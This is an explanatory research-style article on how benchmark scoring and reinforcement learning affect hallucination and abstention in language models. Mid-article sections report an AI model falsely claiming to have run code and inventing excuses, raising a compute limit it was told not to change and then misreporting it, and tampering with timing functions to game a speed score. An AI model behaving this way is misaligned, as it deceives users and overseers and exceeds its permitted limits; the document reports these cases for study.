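The accuracy gap may suggest that o4-mini has more knowledge. Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should never abstain. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, with 76.7% wrong and 1.5% unanswered, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. This reversed the ranking, and the difference between the models was statistically significant both with and without these instructions. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) examines whether accuracy changes under different incentives because capability changes or only because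 the threshold for answering does. Here only the threshold changed, since the model and the questions stayed the same.

The same numbers also show that GPT-5-mini had chosen its abstentions fairly well. When told to guess, it attempted 61.7% more of the questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, a success rate of about 9%. On the questions it had answered voluntarily, it was right 43% of the time. (The comparison is approximate, because its other answers may have changed a little between the two runs.)

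In a September 2025 blog post, Kalai and colleagues give figures from a separate run, taken from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. In that run, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, and left 52% unanswered. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left 1% unanswered. The two models score equally if a wrong answer loses 2/49, or about 0.04, of the credit a right answer earns, so the conclusion is the same.

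### Stating the penalty in the question

An undisclosed error penalty can change which model wins, but models can't adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state in the test question how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. A closed rubric leaves this out. In their experiment, the prompt for L = 3 offered 75% credit for an abstention and told the model to abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right.

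The experiment tests whether a developer who looked at the scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method is a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two responses agree. If they do, it gives the first response, and if not, it says "I don't know".

In February 2026 the researchers tried this on the full SimpleQA set with four frontier models, which the paper lists as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The code's readme, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5 but gives the same total cost to the cent, so it is unclear which OpenAI model they used. Each cell in the table below gives the score without the check, then with it.

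| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy (the "Closed, L = 0" column) in all four models, by 3 to 13 points. It also lowered the error rate, which is accuracy minus the closed score at L = 1, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check. With the rubric stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

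The penalty itself seems to account for most of the effect, so the experiment supports penalizing errors more strongly than it supports announcing the penalty. At L = 1, the check helped all four models even under the closed rubric, which didn't tell them about a penalty. The open rubric reverses the result only at L = 0, where the researchers used a different check. The prompt there told the models never to abstain, so each model picked the better of its two responses instead of declining when they disagreed. That would probably raise accuracy a little under a closed rubric too.

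Stating the rubric had some effect on the models. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At L = 0, telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so the usual accuracy figure had considerably understated how many questions it could answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues report that, in all cases but one, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose.

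But it didn't rise nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was at least 75% sure.

### Did the grading cause the guessing?

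A scoring rule can favour guessing without being the reason a particular model guesses. Kalai and colleagues accept this in the blog post, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The incentive they describe affects models through their developers.

A benchmark's scoring directly affects a model's behaviour only when developers train the model on that benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers also use for reinforcement learning. Any response that doesn't produce the right number gets zero reward, so training never favours an abstention over a wrong answer. Changing how a leaderboard scores GSM8K would not affect a training run unless the developer also changed the reward.

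Accuracy-only benchmarks didn't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from releasing models that abstain a lot, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy there than the older o4-mini. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of SimpleQA unanswered when the prompt didn't include a rubric. The benchmarks may still have made such models rarer or delayed them, but these examples don't show whether they did.

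Accuracy-only grading also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right will often give full credit to "probably 3 July, but I'm not sure" if the date is correct, in which case the model gains nothing by hiding its doubt. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks models how confident they are, most of the models tested in mid-2025 had a calibration error above 70%, and every reported accuracy was below 30%. Something besides the accuracy score must be causing that overconfidence, perhaps human or automated raters that score confident-sounding answers higher.

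*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether training rewards lead models to invent citations, which take effort to check. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with invented references looks as well supported as one with real references unless someone looks them up. If post-training rewards the appearance of support, post-trained models should invent more citations than their base models.

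Naboulsi publicly registered predictions, then tested twelve open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

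However, the prediction most specific to reward hacking failed. Some of the questions had no correct citation, while others had a real but obscure one that a model was unlikely to have memorized. The model can't produce a correct reference in either case, but the honest answers would differ. If training had taught models to fabricate where doing so is rewarded, the rise should have been larger where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It wasn't, either in the original twelve models or after Naboulsi added three more. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since a model that simply follows instructions would also supply more references when asked for them. Settling the question would require changing only the reward during training.

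Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, must always produce some continuation and cannot withhold one. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than whether a statement is true, so when the training data are thin, it produces something plausible. In their view, only an external fact-checking system can prevent this, and they report that theirs, the Licensing Oracle, blocked every false answer in their tests.

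A better scoring rule gives a model no new facts, but a transformer can still produce "I don't know", since that is also a continuation. One objection is that abstention is just another learned pattern, which the model can't apply where it is needed because it has no access to its own ignorance. The SimpleQA figures are evidence against this. GPT-5-mini was right 43% of the time on questions it chose to answer and about 9% of the time on the extra ones it attempted under instruction, so something in the model distinguished the two groups. An external checker that works shows that external checking is enough for the questions it covers, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

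### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Open rubrics measure a model's judgement only if the model responds to the stakes and not just to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, distinguished these two responses using twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, sometimes with the added line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

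At a threshold of 75%, adding that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 points. Without it, the stricter threshold made the models abstain *less*, by 5.5 points. Other changes of wording at the same 75% threshold also mattered more than the number did:

| Wording at a 75% threshold | Abstention rate |
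|---|---|
| Request for a brief reply added | 9% |
| One paraphrase of the rule | 10% |
| Original wording | 20% |
| Rule given as points lost for an error | 24% |
| Another paraphrase of the rule | 35% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold given | 55% |
| "I abstain" line added | 91% |

Moon also followed individual questions across five thresholds. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold should decline it at every higher one. In the original format, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and the worst model broke it on 40%.

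To test whether the models failed only because they couldn't estimate their chance of being right, Moon gave them the probability. Each prompt included a candidate answer, its probability of being correct and the threshold, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31, but this hardly carried over to their own answers. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

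These models are much weaker than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which mostly abstained more as the threshold rose. On a cleaned version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four finished models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Larger models may be better at following a stated threshold, but the evidence on older large models is mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 models 1,273 medical exam questions under five penalty conditions, and none of the models ever abstained. On harder graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% without a penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100. If a correct answer earns 1 point, that penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Moon cites another test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

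Training can teach some of this behaviour, but so far not very reliably. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. At 75% it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but was equally vulnerable to the added line. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier attempt to train models on stated targets failed to make them behave differently at different targets, and proposes a new training method to achieve this.

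A benchmark could therefore show a large rise in abstention that the penalty did not cause. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

### Questions without a rubric

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are more realistic because chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. They compare open rubrics to exams, where students know they are being tested and guess more than they would in ordinary life. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use doesn't have to stay in what they call "exam mode".

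But an open rubric also marks the question as part of a test. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess at everything when no threshold is given, and the benchmark would not detect it. KRWG (2026), a New Mexico public broadcaster that summarized an article in *Science*, reports a related worry from Hao Peng of the University of Illinois, who thinks that even models trained to say "I don't know" are likely to "game the system" for the reward.

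Testing the model's default behaviour requires a penalty that the model isn't told about. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does this by giving commercial systems plain questions and applying the penalty afterwards. It describes the result as a measure of the abstention behaviour a product ships with, which is what its users get. The drawback is that someone else has chosen the penalty. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam with an unspecified penalty for errors, which students could fairly complain about.

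The right penalty can differ even for the same question. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless but could be very harmful if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. In some tasks, a failed attempt does little harm. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding stated thresholds to SWE-bench, while Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that attempts which might not work can be useful in coding, unlike invented facts. A developer who tests every patch may well prefer a model that always tries, but one who merges patches without checking them should want a penalty.

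Hedged answers are also difficult to grade, because "I would guess 1912" is partly an answer and partly an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues say that their three outcomes are deliberately simple and that future tests should handle such phrasing. The treatment of borderline cases can change the results considerably. Under the original wording, Moon's main grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these had no explicit abstention in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, a grader that judged the whole reply counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that checked only the first sentence for an explicit abstention counted 1%.

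*AgentAbstain* (2026) found a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no critical action but never told the user why. The benchmark counts this as a failure. Giving full credit for it would raise Kimi K2.5's score by 24 points and noticeably change the ranking of the 17 models, while half credit would leave the ranking almost unchanged.

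### Penalties in human exams and in newer benchmarks

Error penalties are much older than language models. As the blog post notes, some standardized tests have long deducted points for wrong answers or given partial credit for blanks. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applies several exam scoring schemes to models, including the classic one that deducts 1/(N − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with N options. A random pick then has an expected score of

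1/N − ((N − 1)/N) × 1/(N − 1) = 0,

so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

This penalty is mild compared with those in the open-rubric experiment. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point and the confidence threshold is 25%. A student who can rule out one option has a one in three chance of guessing correctly among the rest, and gains a ninth of a point on average by doing so. The scheme is meant to correct for luck, not to make people abstain unless they are nearly sure. The comparison with students also depends on people adjusting their guessing sensibly when they know the rules. Kalai and colleagues cite no exam data for this, and scores could reflect a student's willingness to take risks as well as their knowledge.

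A few prominent evaluations adopted penalties for wrong answers in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer, the same rule as the main score of AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis includes a measure of hallucination in its main ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5.0 of the index. Accuracy accounts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond, another knowledge test in the index, counts for 10% and still uses right-or-wrong grading.

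Those weights don't correspond to any fixed penalty, because the hallucination rate divides errors by the number of questions a model failed to get right. Of the two invented models from earlier, Model A (60 correct, 30 wrong, 10 abstentions) would get 6 points for accuracy and 1.25 for its hallucination rate, a total of 7.25 out of 15. Model B (50 correct, 10 wrong, 40 abstentions) is more cautious and would score higher, with 5 + 4 = 9. One more guess would raise B's score only if the guess was more than about 56% likely to be right. For A the threshold is about 95%, so the rule is stricter with the model that already answers more.

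It also gives credit for abstentions that show no judgement. If A withheld a random third of its answers, its total would rise from 7.25 to 7.33. A model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points.

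## Why did OpenAI's o3 make more false claims than o1?

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o1 are a real counterpart to the invented models A and B. When o3 replaced o1 in ChatGPT in April 2025, it was better at mathematics and coding but gave about twice as many false answers on PersonQA. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT too, but what changed between the models can be roughly worked out from the published figures.

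OpenAI reported these results in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released on the same day:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models know less. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which produces both more accurate claims and more false ones. It called this effect minor on SimpleQA and more pronounced on PersonQA, and said that finding the cause would take more research. OpenAI probably added the SimpleQA figures later, since the passage covered only PersonQA when the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it in a blog post on 21 April.

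### What the extra answers were worth

The arithmetic needs two assumptions. The first is that the hallucination rate is the share of all questions answered wrongly. The system card doesn't spell this out, but later figures support it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) defines the rate by whether the model answered incorrectly and reports 75.0% for o4-mini on SimpleQA. A month later, the blog post by Kalai and colleagues also reported that o4-mini answered 75% of all SimpleQA questions wrongly.

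The second assumption is that the models left the remaining questions unanswered. If so, o1 would have answered 63% of the PersonQA questions (47% correctly and 16% incorrectly), and o3 would have answered 92% (59% correctly and 33% incorrectly). Of the 29-point increase, 12 points were correct answers and 17 were incorrect. Risk, the share of answers that were incorrect, would have risen from 25% to 36%.

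With an error penalty of L, o1 scores 47 − 16L and o3 scores 59 − 33L. They tie when

L = 12/17 ≈ 0.71,

so o3 comes out ahead only if a false answer costs less than about 0.71 of what a correct one earns. If errors cost as much as correct answers earn, o1 wins by 31 points to 26. Because OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, the tie could lie anywhere between about 0.61 and 0.81. If the hallucination rate were instead a share of attempted questions, the extra attempts would divide into 12 right and 20 wrong, and the tie would be at about 0.6.

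On SimpleQA, the answer rate rose from 91% to 100%, with 2 more points right and 7 more wrong. The change is small, as OpenAI wrote, but the exchange was worse. Only 22% of the net extra attempts succeeded, compared with 41% on PersonQA, and o3 leads only when the penalty is below about 0.29. (Rounding has a large effect here, since the real gain in accuracy could be anything from 1 to 3 points.)

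These are net changes, so they don't show whether o3 also did worse on the questions that o1 had attempted. Suppose there are 100 questions and o3 attempted every question that o1 did, plus 29 that o1 declined. All three of these invented cases match the published totals:

| | On the 63 questions o1 attempted | On the 29 extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 only answered more | 47 right, 16 wrong | 12 right, 17 wrong |
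| o3 knew more but guessed badly | 52 right, 11 wrong | 7 right, 22 wrong |
| o3 got worse on o1's questions | 42 right, 21 wrong | 17 right, 12 wrong |

In the first two cases, o3 could have avoided most or all of its extra errors by abstaining where o1 did. In the third, it would still have made five more errors than o1 on the questions o1 attempted. Telling the cases apart requires each model's answer to each question, but PersonQA is private, and Willison noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about it.

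It is also unclear how well o3 could have chosen which answers to withhold, because OpenAI published no confidence data for PersonQA. If o3 had withheld 29 of its 92 answers at random, about 23 wrong answers would have remained, still more than o1's 16. To match o1, 17 of the 29 withheld answers would have had to be wrong, which would require a confidence signal noticeably better than chance.

### PersonQA results between January and August 2025

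The o1 baseline in this comparison changed over time. OpenAI's system cards say that figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those at launch. Some of the differences were larger. The next table combines the system cards for o3-mini (OpenAI (2025)) and GPT-4.5 (OpenAI (2025)) with the two cards already mentioned, again on the assumption that the remainder is unanswered.

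| Model and month | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, January | 19.6% | 27.4% | 53.0% | 58% |
| o3-mini, January | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, February | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, February | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1, February | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1, April | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3, April | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini, April | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
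| o4-mini, August | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |

Between February and April, o1's answer rate fell by 12 points, and two thirds of the lost answers were correct. Compared with the February o1, o3's accuracy was only 4 points higher, while its error rate was 13 points higher. The penalty per error at which the two models tie therefore falls from 0.71 with the April o1 to 0.31 with the February o1. Part of the gap between o3 and o1 in the April card comes from o1 answering less often than before.

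Between the two o4-mini results, four months apart, the model's error rate fell by 12 points while its accuracy hardly changed. If the only difference was that o4-mini abstained more often, it must have withheld many wrong answers and almost no right ones. That is possible, but OpenAI may also have changed the questions, the grader or the test settings.

With shifts of this size, the exact value of 0.71 isn't very reliable. The direction is more reliable, because o3 answered more questions than either version of o1 and got a larger share of its answers wrong.

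GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, answered even more of PersonQA than o3 did but was wrong on only 19% of the questions. So a model with enough knowledge can have a high answer rate without having o3's error rate. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time.

### Tests without web access

The April card doesn't specify whether the models could search the web during these two tests, but they almost certainly couldn't. TechSpot reported at the time that GPT-4o with web search got 90% of SimpleQA right, compared with o3's 49%. OpenAI ran both tests with browsing off for the August card, and o4-mini's SimpleQA accuracy was 23%, close to its April figure.

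In ChatGPT, o3 could search the web, and OpenAI (2025) said in its release announcement that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as search and code. It also reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. This is consistent with the system card, since a model can be worse at recalling facts about people but better at business analysis. However, the announcement gives no details of the tasks or the grading, so the 20% figure is hard to compare with the PersonQA results.

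Models that perform well overall can also make frequent false statements in longer answers. On *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding assistants, o3 was one of the best performers, yet 10 of its 15 answers contained a hallucination. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models hallucinated in only 7 answers but scored lower, mostly because they left information out. Leaving something out of a long answer is a kind of partial abstention, so this resembles the tradeoff on short questions. The tradeoff isn't strict, however, because Grok 4 hallucinated in the fewest answers, 6 of 15, and was also a top performer.

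### Claims of actions the model never took

PersonQA counts wrong facts about people. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025), by the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, describes a different kind of false claim. Human testers and AI agents built to probe the pre-release model held more than a thousand conversations with it. Transluce then used Docent, its own analysis tool, to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour.

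The version of o3 that Transluce tested had no tools, so it couldn't run code, but it often claimed to have done so. It once claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and claimed to have tested it. When the user questioned this, o3 produced what looked like output from a test program, including running times. The number was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 attributed the error first to a typing mistake and then to a clipboard glitch. It also said the real prime was lost because it had already closed the program.

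Falsely claiming to have run code is also an abstention problem, because the truthful response was "I can't run code here". But the transcripts don't show how often ordinary users met these claims, since the testers and agents were looking for failures and the model was not the final version. They also don't explain why o3 made more false claims than o1. Transluce found false claims of running code in o1 and o3-mini too, and found them more often in OpenAI's reasoning models as a group than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

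Transluce suggested several causes, including that training with tools taught o3 to act as if it had them even when it didn't. It also suggested that pretending to run code may help a model solve some training tasks, as working through a program by hand can help a person. The model could then keep pretending on tasks where this doesn't help and only leads it to claim falsely that it ran code.

A third possible cause is that the system normally discards the model's chain of thought between turns, so the model sees only the visible conversation when the user sends another message. If the user asks how it found the prime, the model has no record of what it did and can either admit this or make up a plausible story. This fits well with the prime number conversation, where the story became more elaborate with each question. It can't explain the PersonQA results if that test asks single questions,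 as its description suggests, because there is no earlier reasoning to lose.

A model can also make false reports to serve a goal. In one test described in the system card, Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, gave a model a limit of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had stayed within the original one. Apollo strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal in these tests, so the results are a poor guide to everyday errors. o3 also scored lower than o1 on Apollo's tests for scheming, so a general increase in deception is unlikely to explain the PersonQA result.

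### Why did o3 answer more?

Several outside observers gave the same basic explanation as OpenAI. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee named Sanders said of o3, "It's going to take more swings at the plate," and added that the model guesses repeatedly until it finds a satisfactory answer. This explanation conflates attempting more questions with making more guesses before giving one answer. Attempting more questions increases the number of both correct and false answers, as happened on PersonQA. Making more guesses within one chain of thought need not add errors, and could remove some if the model is good at rejecting bad guesses.

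*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, an independent analysis from June 2025, attributed the increase to overconfidence that OpenAI had apparently trained into its newer models. It doubted that reasoning was responsible, because GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, showed a similar pattern. It also cited a public leaderboard that tests models on questions a supplied text can't answer, where nearly all OpenAI models declined less often and hallucinated more than the latest Google and Anthropic models. This is evidence that the cause lies in OpenAI's training, but it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

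OpenAI spokeswoman Gaby Raila also rejected a general link, telling the *New York Times* that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025). The newspaper's own report, reprinted by The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), was more pessimistic and said that even the companies didn't know why hallucinations were getting worse.

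The most specific proposed explanation is that o3's training rewarded guessing. Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who had worked at OpenAI, suggested to the press that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series may amplify problems that ordinary post-training usually reduces. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, as on GSM8K, a model earns no more for abstaining than for answering wrongly. More such training should then produce more guessing, and OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power to train o3 as it had used before.

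Other behaviour of o3 at least shows that it sometimes pursued a high score at the expense of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts at METR's tasks. In one task, which was to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timing functions so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. Inventing an answer about a person is much milder and may have a different cause.

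On PersonQA, o3-mini seems to be a counterexample. OpenAI also trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, yet it left almost two thirds of the questions unanswered. But o3-mini was not cautious in general. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that it got 15% of SimpleQA right and 80.3% wrong, which leaves less than 5% unanswered. It may have declined more often on PersonQA because the questions are about people. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests for personal data, so a few of the unanswered questions could be privacy refusals. Compared with o1, o3's answer rate rose far more on PersonQA than on SimpleQA, which would be expected if o3 was simply less reluctant to discuss people. OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm this explanation.

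The reward explanation is plausible, but comparing o1 with o3 can't establish it, because too much else changed. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools and rebuilt its safety training data, including the examples of what to refuse. It hasn't published the rewards it used or explained how the two models' pretraining differed. A proper test would start from one model, change only the reinforcement learning, and count the abstentions before and after.

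## Does training models to reason make them abstain less?

Nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on o3, but developers often release open models both with and without reasoning training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two such pairs. In both, the reasoning version abstained much less often on questions that have no good answer.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. The questions are of six kinds:

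| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
| Stale knowledge | What is the audience score of a TV series' newest season? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative inventor alive? |
| Missing context | A counselor advised Betty and James. Which of them wants to study science? |
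| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |

The datasets also include answerable questions to detect over-abstention, which was rare. Abstention here includes asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and answering with clear caveats. A Llama model classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
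|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Its reasoning version, s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other. It fell even on mathematics and science questions with missing information, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. One question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall but doesn't give the ladder's length. In its chain of thought, s1.1 identified the missing length and tried several possible values, then picked one of the four options anyway.

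Larger models were no better at abstaining. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions, the 70-billion version on 64% and the 405-billion version on 68%. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from reinforcement learning. Both reasoning models learned by imitating a stronger model's chains of thought, so this training did not reward them directly. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, reduced abstention from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These drops are much smaller than the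 24-point drop, and classifier errors could account for them.

Other models show the same gap between ordinary and reasoning versions. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared six pairs with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a prompt that warned that information might be missing. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while every reasoning version was worse at abstaining. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that don't exist, also reports more hallucination in reasoning models. The reasoning models abstained more readily when asked whether the thing existed, but less readily when asked for details such as its date or place.

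### Why a 5% chance beats abstaining

Training models to reason usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, as accuracy-only grading does. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, an attempt gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0.

A single training step shows how this discourages abstention. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses to the 5% problem, four attempts and four abstentions.

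- About 81% of the time, all four attempts fail. Every response scores 0, which is also the average, so nothing changes.
- Otherwise, usually one attempt succeeds and the average is 1/8. The correct answer is 7/8 above the average and the other seven responses are each 1/8 below it. Added up, the attempts gain 7/8 − 3/8 = 1/2 and the abstentions lose 4/8 = 1/2.

An abstention never scores above the average, so each training step either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. A smaller chance of success slows this decline but doesn't reverse it.

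Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, apply the confidence threshold to training. If a correct answer earns reward r, an abstention earns b and an attempt succeeds with probability p, training favours attempts when p × r exceeds b. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with a reward for "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so abstaining was the better choice only if it earned more than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. Across their runs, the model never stopped answering when attempts earned more on average. Training also raises p, which favours attempts further.

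The calculation doesn't directly cover questions that have no answer. Every response to these scores 0, so training on them has no effect, and any drop in abstention on them must carry over from other prompts. The reward also can't reduce abstention on prompts where the model never abstains. Both points may help explain why Tülu 3 changed so little.

### The "hallucination tax"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured abstention in the same models before and after reinforcement learning in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

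Reinforcement learning reduced abstention on unanswerable problems in all four models. Before this training, the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters abstained on 30% of a set of word problems that people had made unanswerable and answered the other 70%. Afterward, it abstained on 8%.

To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable. It could

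- delete a necessary fact,
- make a fact vague,
- add an impossible condition,
- ask about something the problem never mentions, or
- remove the question itself.

For example, one problem concerns subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, and the altered version replaces that range with "some positive integers". The changes had to be subtle enough that a model would need to reason to find them. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered problems and judged 87% properly unanswerable.

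They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by altered ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. These are the results for the same Qwen model:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| *Abstention on unanswerable questions* | | |
| Word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Altered competition problems | 2% | 90% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| *Accuracy on answerable problems* | | |
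| GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 25% | 23% |
| Minerva | 23% | 19% |
| AMC 2023 | 57% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average. The largest drop was on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The smallest model hardly benefited from the mix with 10% unanswerable problems, abstaining on 4% of the word problems, and needed 30% before it abstained reliably.

The model's 99% score on factual questions shows that abstention spread to a new subject, but not that the model can tell which factual questions are answerable. All 1,032 of those questions are unanswerable, so a model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The answerable tests contain only mathematics. Shi and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking the score as a sign that the model learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

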